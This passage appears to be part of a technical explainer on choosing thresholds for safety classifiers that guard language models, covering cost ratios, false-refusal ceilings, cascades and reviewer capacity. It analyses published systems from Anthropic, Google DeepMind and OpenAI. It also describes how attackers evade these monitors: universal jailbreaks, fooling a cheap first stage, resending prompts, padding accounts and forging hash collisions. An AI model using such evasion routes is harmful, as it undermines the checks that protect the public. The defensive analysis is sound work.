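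| Cost ratio | Miss weight 5 (0.7% FPR) | Miss weight 1 (0.21% FPR) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2,585 | −217 | No filter |
| 50 | −486 | 413 | Miss weight 1 |
| 100 | 214 | 623 | Miss weight 1 |
| 300 | 681 | 763 | Miss weight 1 |
| 1,000 | 844 | 812 | Miss weight 5 |
| 10,000 | 907 | 831 | Miss weight 5 |

A developer can choose between the two settings without knowing the exact ratio, unless their estimated range includes 600. If they believe the ratio is between 50 and 500, they can choose the looser setting, and if they believe it is over 1,000, they can choose the stricter one.

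In that case the developer can average over the range, but it has to average the costs, not the ratio. Suppose a miss is equally likely to cost 100 or 10,000 times as much as a false refusal. If only the cost of a miss is uncertain, the average miss costs as much as 5,050 false refusals, and the stricter setting is better. If only the cost of a false refusal is uncertain, the average false refusal costs about 0.005 misses, a ratio of about 200, and the looser setting is better. With dangerous misuse, the cost of a miss is usually more uncertain, since most misses may lead to nothing and a few to disaster. Averaging then favours a stricter threshold than the typical case would suggest.

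Cost curves, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte developed, also allow for uncertainty about the base rate. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the costs in one number:

$$x = \frac{b \times C_{FN}}{b \times C_{FN} + (1-b) \times C_{FP}}$$

Each operating point becomes a straight line from its false positive rate at $x$ = 0 to its miss rate at $x$ = 1. The height of the line is the expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, so the lowest line at any $x$ marks the best threshold. The lines for the two Gemini settings cross at $x$ = 0.057, which corresponds to the same cost ratio of about 600 at a base rate of 0.01%.

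When harm is rare, doubling the base rate changes $x$ by almost exactly as much as doubling the cost of a miss. Suppose a developer estimates that the base rate is between 0.005% and 0.02% and the cost ratio is between 500 and 2,000. Together, these ranges are equivalent to a cost ratio between 250 and 4,000 at a base rate of 0.01%, which is too wide a range to choose between the two settings. If labelled traffic then showed that the base rate was close to 0.02%, the range would narrow to between 1,000 and 4,000, and the stricter setting would be better throughout that range, without any new information about the costs.

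## Setting the threshold from a limit on false refusals

People who set a threshold together may not agree on even a range for the cost ratio. A biosecurity specialist and a product manager could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. They may find it easier to agree on a limit, such as refusing at most one harmless request in 1,000. They can then choose the threshold that catches the most harmful requests within that limit.

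Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it for hypothesis tests. It sets a ceiling $\alpha$ on one error rate and minimises the other:

$$\text{maximise TPR subject to FPR} \le \alpha$$

*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies the Neyman-Pearson approach from hypothesis testing to classifiers. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps the false positive rate under the ceiling. Finding it does not require a base rate, error costs, calibrated scores or harmful examples. The cost rule, by contrast, requires known costs and does not explicitly limit false positives, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes.

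### Reading the threshold off harmless scores

Suppose the ceiling is 0.1%. The simplest method has three steps:

1. Collect 10,000 harmless requests that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 9,990th score as the threshold, so that the ten requests above it (0.1%) are the only ones flagged.

This method exceeds the ceiling about half the time, because the ten flags were counted in a sample and the true rate may be higher. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 data sets, with a threshold set on each one for a 5% ceiling. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate of false positives below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

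Their solution is to pick a higher score from the same sorted list. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ harmless scores, then

$$P(\text{true FPR} > \alpha) \le \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} (1-\alpha)^j \alpha^{n-j}$$

The right-hand side is the chance of seeing at most $n-k$ flags in the sample if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. The developer picks the smallest $k$ that brings that chance below a tolerance $\delta$, commonly 5%. For 10,000 requests and a 0.1% ceiling, this gives the 9,996th score, which leaves four flags in the sample instead of the ten that 0.1% would allow.

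| Harmless requests in the sample | Flags allowed by the simple method | Flags allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 947 |

The safety margin lowers recall when the sample is small. With 10,000 requests, the true false positive rate will typically be around 0.05%, half the ceiling. For a classifier with a gap of three standard deviations, recall is then about 39% instead of 46%. With 100,000 requests, it rises to about 44%.

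*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) also raises the rank to guarantee the ceiling. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a formula that gives a suitable rank without a search, but the formula's guarantee requires at least $4/(\alpha\delta)$ harmless examples, which is 80,000 here. The search can work with 3,000.

All these guarantees assume the requests are independent, but false flags cluster on particular users and subjects, so 10,000 messages from 200 people contain much less information than 10,000 messages from 10,000 people. Sampling one message per user would help but would give heavy users too little weight.

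### The cost ratio behind a ceiling

A ceiling avoids the argument about costs, but like any threshold it implies a cost ratio, which comes from rearranging the formula for the slope of the ROC curve:

$$\text{implied cost ratio} = \frac{1-b}{b \times \text{slope}}$$

The table gives the implied ratios for the same classifier at three base rates.

| Ceiling on false positives | Recall | Ratio at a base rate of 0.1% | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
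|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 84 | 840 | 8,400 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 8.5 | 85 | 850 |
| 0.05% | 39% | 4.6 | 46 | 460 |
| 0.01% | 24% | 1.3 | 13 | 130 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, a developer who limits false positives to 0.05% is acting as if a miss were only 46 times as bad as a false refusal. That ratio might be reasonable for phishing, but few people would accept it for a nerve agent recipe. A developer should therefore work out the ratio a limit implies before adopting it, even if nobody can say exactly what the ratio should be.

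A fixed ceiling also responds badly to changes in the base rate. If a new jailbreak makes harmful requests ten times as common, the implied ratio falls to about a tenth of what it was. The cost rule would then lower the threshold, but the ceiling leaves it unchanged.

### Anthropic's 0.38% figure

Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their 2025 system in this way. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in their test set, provided that the whole system stayed within three limits:

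- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on WildChat conversations with several turns
- at most 5% false positives on single-turn WildChat requests
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals

They then measured refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai's free and Pro users. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the model's own refusal rate. These classifiers looked only for chemical weapons content. The same paper's 1.74% false positive rate is for a system with different rules that covered a wider range of weapons.

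An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 more refusals. Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 system describes this increase as not statistically significant, and the paper shows 95% confidence intervals only as error bars on a chart. The announcement's conclusion appears to be based on separate error bars for the guarded and unguarded systems. If the researchers ran both systems on the same conversations, and the 19 were those that the classifiers blocked and the model would have answered, a paired comparison would be a better test. It would put the increase between about 0.23 and 0.59 percentage points, so the interval would exclude zero.

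The 0.38% figure is a share of conversations, but Cunningham and colleagues call it simply a refusal rate and compare it with their own system's 0.05%, which is a share of queries. Anthropic reports the difference as an 87% drop. Some of that drop may come from the change of unit, because a conversation with several queries has several chances to be refused. The 2026 paper contains a better comparison. Its own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, so the final system's rate is about a third lower.

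### From 0.1% of WildChat to production traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set the first three systems below to the same limit, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. In the two-stage system, they applied the limit to the second stage alone. They do not give a calibration target for the final system.

| System | Model it guarded | Production queries refused | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team attempts |
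|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The final system's 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment. According to an appendix, the production rates were measured in the first week after deployment, so the figures may cover different time periods as well as different models.

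All three calibrated systems refused a smaller share of Claude's traffic than of WildChat, but the reduction ranged from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. A limit set on a public sample therefore did not reliably predict the refusal rate in use. Here the rate in use was below the limit, but it might be above it for a product with many chemists.

The last column measures how often paid testers got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It is evidence of robustness against those testers, not an estimate of the miss rate in live traffic. The final system had the lowest rate, but with only one failure in about 198,000 attempts, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000. That range includes the measured rates of all the other systems. The final system also refused more queries than the two-stage system, so any gain in robustness could come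 partly from a stricter operating point rather than a better classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues give neither a precision nor a base rate for the final system, so readers cannot tell how many of its refusals were of legitimate requests. They also give no separate rate for scientists. They report that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did, and this probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final system's decision on suspicious exchanges.

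Sharma and colleagues had published more data on science questions in 2025, though only from test sets. Their classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions. On 1,000 chemistry-related requests from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. This 3.4-point increase is nine times the one they measured on general traffic. If 1% of Claude's traffic resembled the GPQA questions, that traffic would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall refusal rate.

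### Which harmless sample to use

The same ceiling on false refusals gives a different threshold for each sample of harmless requests. Suppose scores, measured in standard deviations, average 0 for ordinary requests, 1 for hard negatives and 3 for harmful requests. The table applies a 0.1% ceiling to three samples.

| Sample used to set the threshold | Threshold | Recall | Ordinary requests flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
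|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests only | 3.09 | 46% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 99% ordinary, 1% hard negatives | 3.14 | 44% | 0.08% | 1.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 4.09 | 14% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

When the threshold is set on the ordinary sample, the hospital security engineer is 18 times as likely to be refused as the average user. Holding the engineer's false refusal rate to the same 0.1% limit would cut recall by more than two-thirds. Adding hard negatives to the sample at their natural rate barely changes the threshold, because they are too few to affect the average false refusal rate much.

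A developer who cares about such users needs a separate ceiling for them, usually looser than the general one. Sharma and colleagues, for example, allowed an increase of 5 points on OR-Bench but only half a point on multi-turn WildChat conversations. When there are several ceilings, the first one reached determines the threshold, so the developer should publish which one that was.

WildChat is public, so a developer can run every version of a classifier on the same conversations without using private logs. But WildChat's users are not Claude's users, and some of their requests are harmful. Recent traffic from the product is a better basis for the final threshold.

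A sample of live traffic also contains some harmful requests, which tend to score highest. At a base rate of 0.01% and a ceiling of 0.05% on false refusals, they could take up a fifth of the permitted flags and push the threshold somewhat too high. At a ceiling of 0.01%, they could take up all the permitted flags. Reviewers can remove them by reading only the highest-scoring requests, because lower scores don't affect the threshold. In a sample of 100,000 requests with a 0.05% ceiling, reading the top hundred or so should be enough.

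### How many harmless examples it takes

By the rule of three, showing that the false-flag rate is at most 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless requests with no false flags, and showing that it is at most 0.01% takes about 30,000.

These are minimum sizes, and a good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true false positive rate is 0.025%, half the ceiling, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false flags in 6,000 requests. A larger test can allow some false flags.

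| Purpose | Harmless requests | False flags |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 0.05% | 6,000 | None allowed |
| Show the same, with a 90% chance of success if the true rate is 0.025% | 51,000 | Up to 17 allowed |
| Estimate a rate of 0.05% to within half its value | 31,000 | About 15 expected |
| Estimate a rate of 0.05% to within 10% of its value | 770,000 | About 384 expected |

The last row follows from the usual formula for a 95% interval, with $p$ as the false positive rate:

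$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (1-p)}{0.1^2 \times p}$$

The 5,000 conversations in the 2025 paper were enough to detect an increase of 0.38% but would be too few to study a rate of 0.05%, because they would produce only two or three refusals. A sample of 770,000 requests is practical if it comes from live traffic, since reviewers need to read only the few hundred that the classifier flags.

### A ceiling on misses

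A developer more worried about misses can instead cap the miss rate and refuse as few harmless requests as the cap allows. The developer then sets the threshold from the scores of harmful examples.

Conformal risk control, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, gives a simple version of this. Suppose a developer has $n$ harmful examples that played no part in training, and $m$ of them score below a proposed threshold. The method accepts the highest threshold for which

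$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 1,000 harmful examples and a 5% ceiling on the miss rate, a developer can allow 49 misses. The miss rate on new examples will average at most 5% over the possible samples, although a particular sample may give a higher rate. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the threshold it actually uses meets the ceiling can allow only 38 misses.

A ceiling on the miss rate can cause a great many false refusals. For the classifier with a gap of three standard deviations, a 5% miss rate requires a false positive rate of 8.8%. At a base rate of 0.01%, choosing that threshold implies treating a miss as about 15,000 times as bad as a false refusal.

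Some classifiers return only "block" or "allow", so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) adapts the reverse design to this case. Its classifier is a general-purpose language model with instructions on what to block, and the method searches for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping missed attacks under a ceiling.

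In the simpler of their two methods, an automatic tool writes 20 candidate sets of instructions. The researchers test each one on attacks held back from the writing stage, calculate an upper confidence limit on its miss rate, and discard it if that limit exceeds the ceiling. They then choose the remaining candidate that passes the most harmless requests. Testing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one will meet the ceiling by luck, so each is allowed only a 0.5% chance of error to keep the overall chance at 10%. Even a candidate that missed nothing would have to be tested on at least 51 attacks to be certified at a 10% ceiling, and at least 528 at a 1% ceiling.

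This method could not certify anything in four of twelve prompt injection tests. The second method succeeded in all twelve. It uses earlier test results to guide rewriting, and its access to the held-back attacks is limited so that the guarantee stays valid. The table gives its results on BIPIA, a prompt injection benchmark, with two models as the judge.

| Ceiling on misses | GPT-4o-mini: attacks missed | Harmless blocked | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks missed | Harmless blocked |
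|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% | 1% | 22% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Miss rates on fresh test data stayed under the ceiling every time, but even at the loosest ceiling, more than one in ten harmless requests were blocked. Results were better on another collection, Deepset, where GPT-5.4-mini blocked 6% of harmless requests at the 10% ceiling and 1% at the 20% ceiling. Either rate would still be far too high for a general chatbot that refused every flagged request.

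A developer may want to limit both false positives and misses, but a single threshold often cannot meet both ceilings. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) controls both errors by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided and counting errors only among the cases it decides. A simpler version uses one threshold for each ceiling. For the classifier with a gap of three standard deviations, a 0.1% ceiling on false positives and a 5% ceiling on misses would leave nearly 9% of harmless requests undecided, and these would need some other check.

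### Why a miss guarantee fails against attackers

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future requests resemble the sample. This is roughly true of harmless requests over short periods, since ordinary users are not trying to set off the classifier. But attackers change their requests in response to what gets blocked. A threshold that misses 5% of last month's attacks may miss most of next month's, and collecting more of last month's attacks would not help.

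Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate does not cover a change in the mix of attacks or an attacker who adapts. They tested adaptive attacks separately by allowing up to 100 attempts per attack and counting a miss if any attempt got through. The miss rate rose to about 80% for instructions from two ordinary optimisation tools, but stayed at or below 7% for the instructions certified at a 10% ceiling. This is encouraging, but the certified instructions also blocked 42% of harmless requests, and another form of attack could give a different result.

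A classifier that does well on a test set can still fail against people who adapt to it. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked over 95% of the synthetic jailbreaks in Sharma and colleagues' tests. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week trying to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a single approach that worked on every question. The participants had advantages that real attackers would lack, including an automatic grader that told them when they had succeeded, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

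A ceiling on misses is still useful for checking a classifier against known attacks. A developer can add each newly discovered attack to the sample and confirm that an updated classifier still catches enough of the sample. The result applies only to known attacks, so the developer has to keep paying people to look for others.

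## Thresholds in systems with several stages

When a single threshold cannot keep both false refusals and misses low enough, a developer can use a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute scores all traffic and escalates suspicious items to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The first stage can flag freely because flagged items are checked again rather than refused. If it flags the hospital engineer's question, the developer pays for some extra computation and the engineer may wait slightly longer for an answer.

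### How a first stage raises the base rate

Suppose again that 1,000 of ten million requests are harmful, and that the first stage catches 98% of the harmful requests and flags 5% of the harmless ones. It escalates 980 harmful requests and 499,950 harmless ones, all of which it would refuse if it were the only filter. The base rate in the escalated traffic is about 0.2%, twenty times the original rate.

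The second stage is the classifier from the earlier worked example, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The table assumes that the two stages make independent errors.

| | Harmful requests stopped | False refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-stage classifier on all traffic | 950 | 99,990 | 0.94% |
| Cascade | 931 | 5,000 | 16% |

The cascade misses 19 more harmful requests and avoids about 95,000 false refusals. That is a good trade unless a miss is more than 5,000 times as bad as a false refusal. In general,

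$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}_1 \times \text{TPR}_{2|1} \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_{2|1}$$

where $2|1$ marks the second stage's rates on the items that the first stage escalated. Since $\text{TPR}_{2|1}$ is at most 1, overall recall cannot exceed the first stage's recall. Even a perfect second stage would stop only 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests here.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which tests cascades, warns that if an attacker can make the weak model certain that a prompt is harmless, the strong model never reads it. A first stage with 98% recall on last month's attacks may therefore have far lower recall on attacks designed to evade it.

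The second stage also needs a lower threshold than it would if it worked alone, because the first stage has already flagged every request it receives. At a cost ratio of 1,000, a score calibrated on balanced data had to reach 0.91 to make blocking worthwhile when the classifier ran on all traffic. On the escalated traffic, the odds of harm start at about 1 to 510 instead of 1 to 9,999, and the score only has to reach 0.34. This calculation again assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, so a developer should check the threshold on real escalated traffic.

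### When one request fools both stages

The stages' errors are rarely independent. A classifier that uses little compute tends to flag a harmless question about a known breach, and one that uses more compute often does too. Suppose 1% of harmless requests are hard negatives like this. The first stage flags 80% of them, and the second would flag 40%. Both flag other harmless requests less often, so their overall false positive rates are still 5% and 1%.

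| How the false positives overlap | False refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5,000 | 16% |
| Hard negatives often fool both stages | 34,500 | 2.6% |
| The first stage flags everything that fools the second | 99,990 | 0.92% |

In the middle row, the cascade causes seven times as many false refusals as the independent calculation predicts, and about 93% of them fall on hard negatives. In the bottom row, the first stage saves computation but doesn't prevent any false refusals.

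A small correlation is enough to do this. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two stages' flags on harmless requests, then

$$\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1\,\text{FPR}_2 + \rho\sqrt{\text{FPR}_1(1-\text{FPR}_1)\,\text{FPR}_2(1-\text{FPR}_2)}$$

The middle row corresponds to a $\rho$ of only 0.14. Multiplying false positive rates from two separate tests can therefore give a figure several times too low. The developer has to measure the second stage's errors on requests that the first stage escalated.

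The first stage's misses matter less when the second stage would have missed the same requests. If the second stage would have missed everything the first stage missed, the cascade would stop 950 harmful requests, as many as the second stage would stop alone.

A cascade can be more accurate than its best member when the stages' errors are uncorrelated. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues paired several low-compute first stages with a high-compute classifier for bioweapons prompts. At low first-stage thresholds, the pair often did slightly better than the high-compute classifier alone, probably because the first stage removed many more of that classifier's false positives than its true positives. They had not tested the cascades against people attacking them directly, and they doubted that the gain would persist if attackers could reliably avoid triggering the first stage.

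### Anthropic's two cascades

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades for *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the earlier one, both stages were language models, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second. They set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

The cost of a cascade is simple to calculate:

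$$\text{cost} = \text{cost}_1 + f \times \text{cost}_2$$

where $f$ is the share of traffic escalated. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, this cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so halving the escalated share would have saved only about 12%. A developer in this position has little financial reason to raise the first-stage threshold and risk more misses.

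The production system's first stage is a probe of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, which takes almost no compute. Nearly all the remaining compute goes to the second stage and grows in proportion to the share of traffic escalated, which was about 5.5%.

| System | Traffic escalated | Compute, relative to the older input and output classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Single exchange classifier | No second stage | 150% |
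| Two language models | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then language model | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

The two-model cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A factor of about 1.8 came from the routing, and the rest came from the newer second-stage classifier, which used a third as much compute as the old one. The production system cut compute by roughly another factor of eight, for a total reduction of about 40 times.

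The production system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, or roughly one escalated exchange in 110. If it had refused every exchange that crossed the probe's threshold, it would have refused more than one exchange in 20.

The second stage does not decide alone. The system combines the logits of the two classifiers (a logit is the logarithm of the odds that a score implies):

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \times z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \times z_{\text{classifier}}$$

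If the probe puts the chance of harm at 95% and the language model puts it at 5%, the combined score is about 57%. In a plain cascade, the language model's low score would have cleared the exchange. When the scores are combined, a high probe score still counts, which helps when an attack has fooled only the language model but makes it harder to clear a harmless request that the probe has scored too high.

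Combining scores works best when the classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the scores of the probe and a language model classifier were less correlated than those of two language model classifiers. The probe pair also missed fewer attacks than the language model pair and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe pair. The correlations come only from jailbreak attempts. They suggest that the two classifiers miss different attacks, but both could still wrongly flag a biologist's harmless question.

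In the same offline tests, a cascade with the probe blocked more attacks than the language model alone and used a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe itself uses almost no compute, this implies that the cascade escalated only about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates more than five times that share, which takes more compute but leaves fewer attacks below the first threshold.

Adding a first stage that uses little compute did not visibly weaken the defence against paid testers, who succeeded about as rarely as they had against the single exchange classifier. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-model cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

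### Google DeepMind's three-way split

The first stage of a cascade can also decide the clear cases at both ends of the score range. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on the score from their Gemini probe. The system passed prompts below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent only the uncertain prompts in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide.

The upper threshold needs as much care as the threshold of a single classifier, because prompts that score above it are flagged without further review. It saves little money in live traffic, where very few prompts score that high. Its main effect is to prevent the language model from reversing the probe's high-scoring flags. The lower threshold produces most of the savings but also limits recall, since harmful prompts that score below it never reach the language model.

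To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then gradually let the probe classify prompts instead, working inward from the two ends of the score range. At each step, they choose the end where errors rise least per language model call saved. Errors can fall at first because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

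The best cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Its weighted test error was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%), and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning.

These results are uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data. The share of prompts sent to Flash is also unclear, since an appendix gives it as about 3%, not 8%. If 8% were sent and they were of average length, the cost would be about a twelfth of Flash's, so the reported fiftieth implies that the escalated prompts were much shorter or fewer. The case for large savings is still strong, because the probe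 alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, but the case for higher accuracy is weaker.

Kramár and colleagues also considered choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds, which can meet an exact cost budget. They note that an attacker could exploit this by resending a prompt until it got through. The setting with the lowest error never needs randomness, so they could avoid the problem.

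### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

A first stage can screen for a topic rather than for harm. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, describes a fast classifier that checks whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides which category of a biological threat policy the content falls into and whether the user may see it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that GPT-5 had the same kind of first stage.

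OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and reported these results:

| Stage | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons content or risky dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The filter's precision measures how much of the flagged content is about biology, not how much is harmful. OpenAI tested the filter on data meant to represent production traffic, with machine-generated labels. It tested the monitor on deliberately hard examples labelled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor's recall on ordinary harmful requests may therefore be higher, but its precision in use could be much lower, because harmful requests are much rarer in live traffic than in the test set.

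If harmful requests pass the filter as often as other biology requests, the two stages together would catch about 80% of prompts like those in the monitor's test. The main model is another layer, and it answered safely on 87.9% of difficult prompts from testers with biology doctorates. If the filter, monitor and main model failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would produce an unsafe answer that reached the user. The real figure could be much higher, because a jailbreak that hides a request's harmful purpose from the main model may hide it from the monitor too.

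A topic filter protects people who never discuss biology from false refusals, but it gives biologists almost no protection. By design, it escalates about 96% of their requests to the monitor, so their false refusal rate is nearly what it would be if the monitor read everything. The system also scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer, and each scan adds another chance of a false flag. OpenAI acknowledged that favouring recall would sometimes block safe uses.

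OpenAI has since extended its safeguards beyond biology. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cybersecurity capability. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its later model Astra meets its critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that safeguards must cover malicious users both during development and before deployment. The recall and precision figures for ChatGPT agent cover only its biology safeguards, so they do not show how well the cybersecurity safeguards work.

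### How reviewer capacity sets a threshold

The last stage is often a human reviewer, whose time is far scarcer than computation. If reviewers can read 500 requests a day, the developer has to set the threshold so that about 500 requests a day exceed it, however serious each kind of error is. The table applies this limit on the flag rate to ten million daily requests at a base rate of 0.01%, for a classifier with a gap of three standard deviations.

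| Requests reviewed per day | Harmful requests found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 162 | 16% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 377 | 38% | 7.5% |
| 50,000 | 662 | 66% | 1.3% |

Ten times as many reviewers find only about twice as much harm, because the extra requests they read have lower scores. If traffic doubled and the team still read 500 requests a day, recall would drop from 16% to about 12%, even with the same classifier. Better classifiers or an extra automatic stage will often find more harm for the same money than extra reviewers.

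The clinicians who audited the mental health chatbot Ash reached this limit and had to raise their threshold for review. A developer should also leave spare capacity. If flags exceed what reviewers can read by even a few per cent, the backlog grows every day, and a warning about an urgent threat could wait in it for weeks.

### Requiring several flags before acting on an account

A mistaken ban harms a user more than a refused request does, because it removes their access to the whole service and may label them as dangerous. Developers can reduce this risk by banning users only after several flags. The delay may be tolerable for some threats. OpenAI, for example, found in its analysis of biological weapons that an attacker would have to keep probing and using the model for weeks or months. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combines automatic detection with expert review before banning such users,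 and it looks for banned people who return with new accounts.

The table shows the chance of reaching a given number of flags for three invented users. The ordinary user and the security engineer each send 1,000 harmless messages, with false positive rates of 0.05% and 1% respectively. The attacker sends 20 harmful messages, and the classifier catches 80% of such messages. The classifier's errors on each user's messages are independent of one another.

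| Flags required | Ordinary user | Security engineer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 97% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 54% | 99.9% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 0.3% | 1% |

Requiring five flags would reduce the number of people accused among 100,000 ordinary users from 39,000 to about 17, and would still catch the attacker. But almost every security engineer would also be accused. No threshold in the table protects the engineer and catches the attacker reliably. Dividing each user's flags by the number of messages they sent would separate engineers from attackers, until attackers learned to pad their accounts with harmless messages. A person who reads the flagged conversations can often tell the two groups apart, which is a reason to require human review before a ban.

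A count also misses anyone who needs only one or two answers, so a developer still has to block individual requests for the most dangerous information. The developer can use the count to decide what happens to the account.

### Apple's photo-scanning design

Apple proposed a system of this kind in August 2021. It would have checked photos being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. Each photo would have received a NeuralHash, a short code designed to stay the same if somebody resized or slightly altered the image. Apple planned an initial threshold of about 30 matches. The encryption was meant to prevent Apple from learning about any match until an account exceeded that number. Apple could then decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos, and a person would check them before the company reported the account.

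Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Its tests had produced three false matches in 100 million photos, but for the calculation it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. If false matches are independent, the number in an account with $N$ photos approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = N/1{,}000{,}000$, and

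$$P(\text{at least 30 false matches}) = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

The chance of a false flag reaches one in a trillion for an account with about 5.8 million photos, far more than almost anyone owns. With a threshold of one match, the chance would have been nearly 10% for an account with 100,000 photos.

The calculation does not cover deliberate false matches. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with the same code. Somebody could in principle have sent 30 such images to a victim. Apple's answer was a second stage that would check matches on its own servers with a different, secret hash. An image made to fool NeuralHash would probably fail that check.

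Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Many critics had objected less to the error rate than to the scanning itself, because a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and a higher match threshold would not have prevented such a demand.

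## What the two errors cost, and how the response to a flag changes the balance

The cost rule converts a cost ratio into a threshold, but the developer has to supply the ratio. They can estimate it roughly by breaking the cost of each error into parts. This also shows which uncertain part most needs better evidence.

### The parts of each cost

Most harmful requests that get an answer probably lead to nothing, because the person was curious, was testing the system or gave up. The expected cost of a miss is a product of four quantities:

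$$C_{FN} = a \times u \times H \times (1-s)$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the requester would act on the answer, $u$ is how much the answer raises the chance of success compared with other sources (developers call this uplift), $H$ is the size of the harm, and $s$ is the chance that something later stops the attempt. For biology, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) lists DNA order screening, institutional oversight and the practical difficulty of making a weapon among these later barriers.

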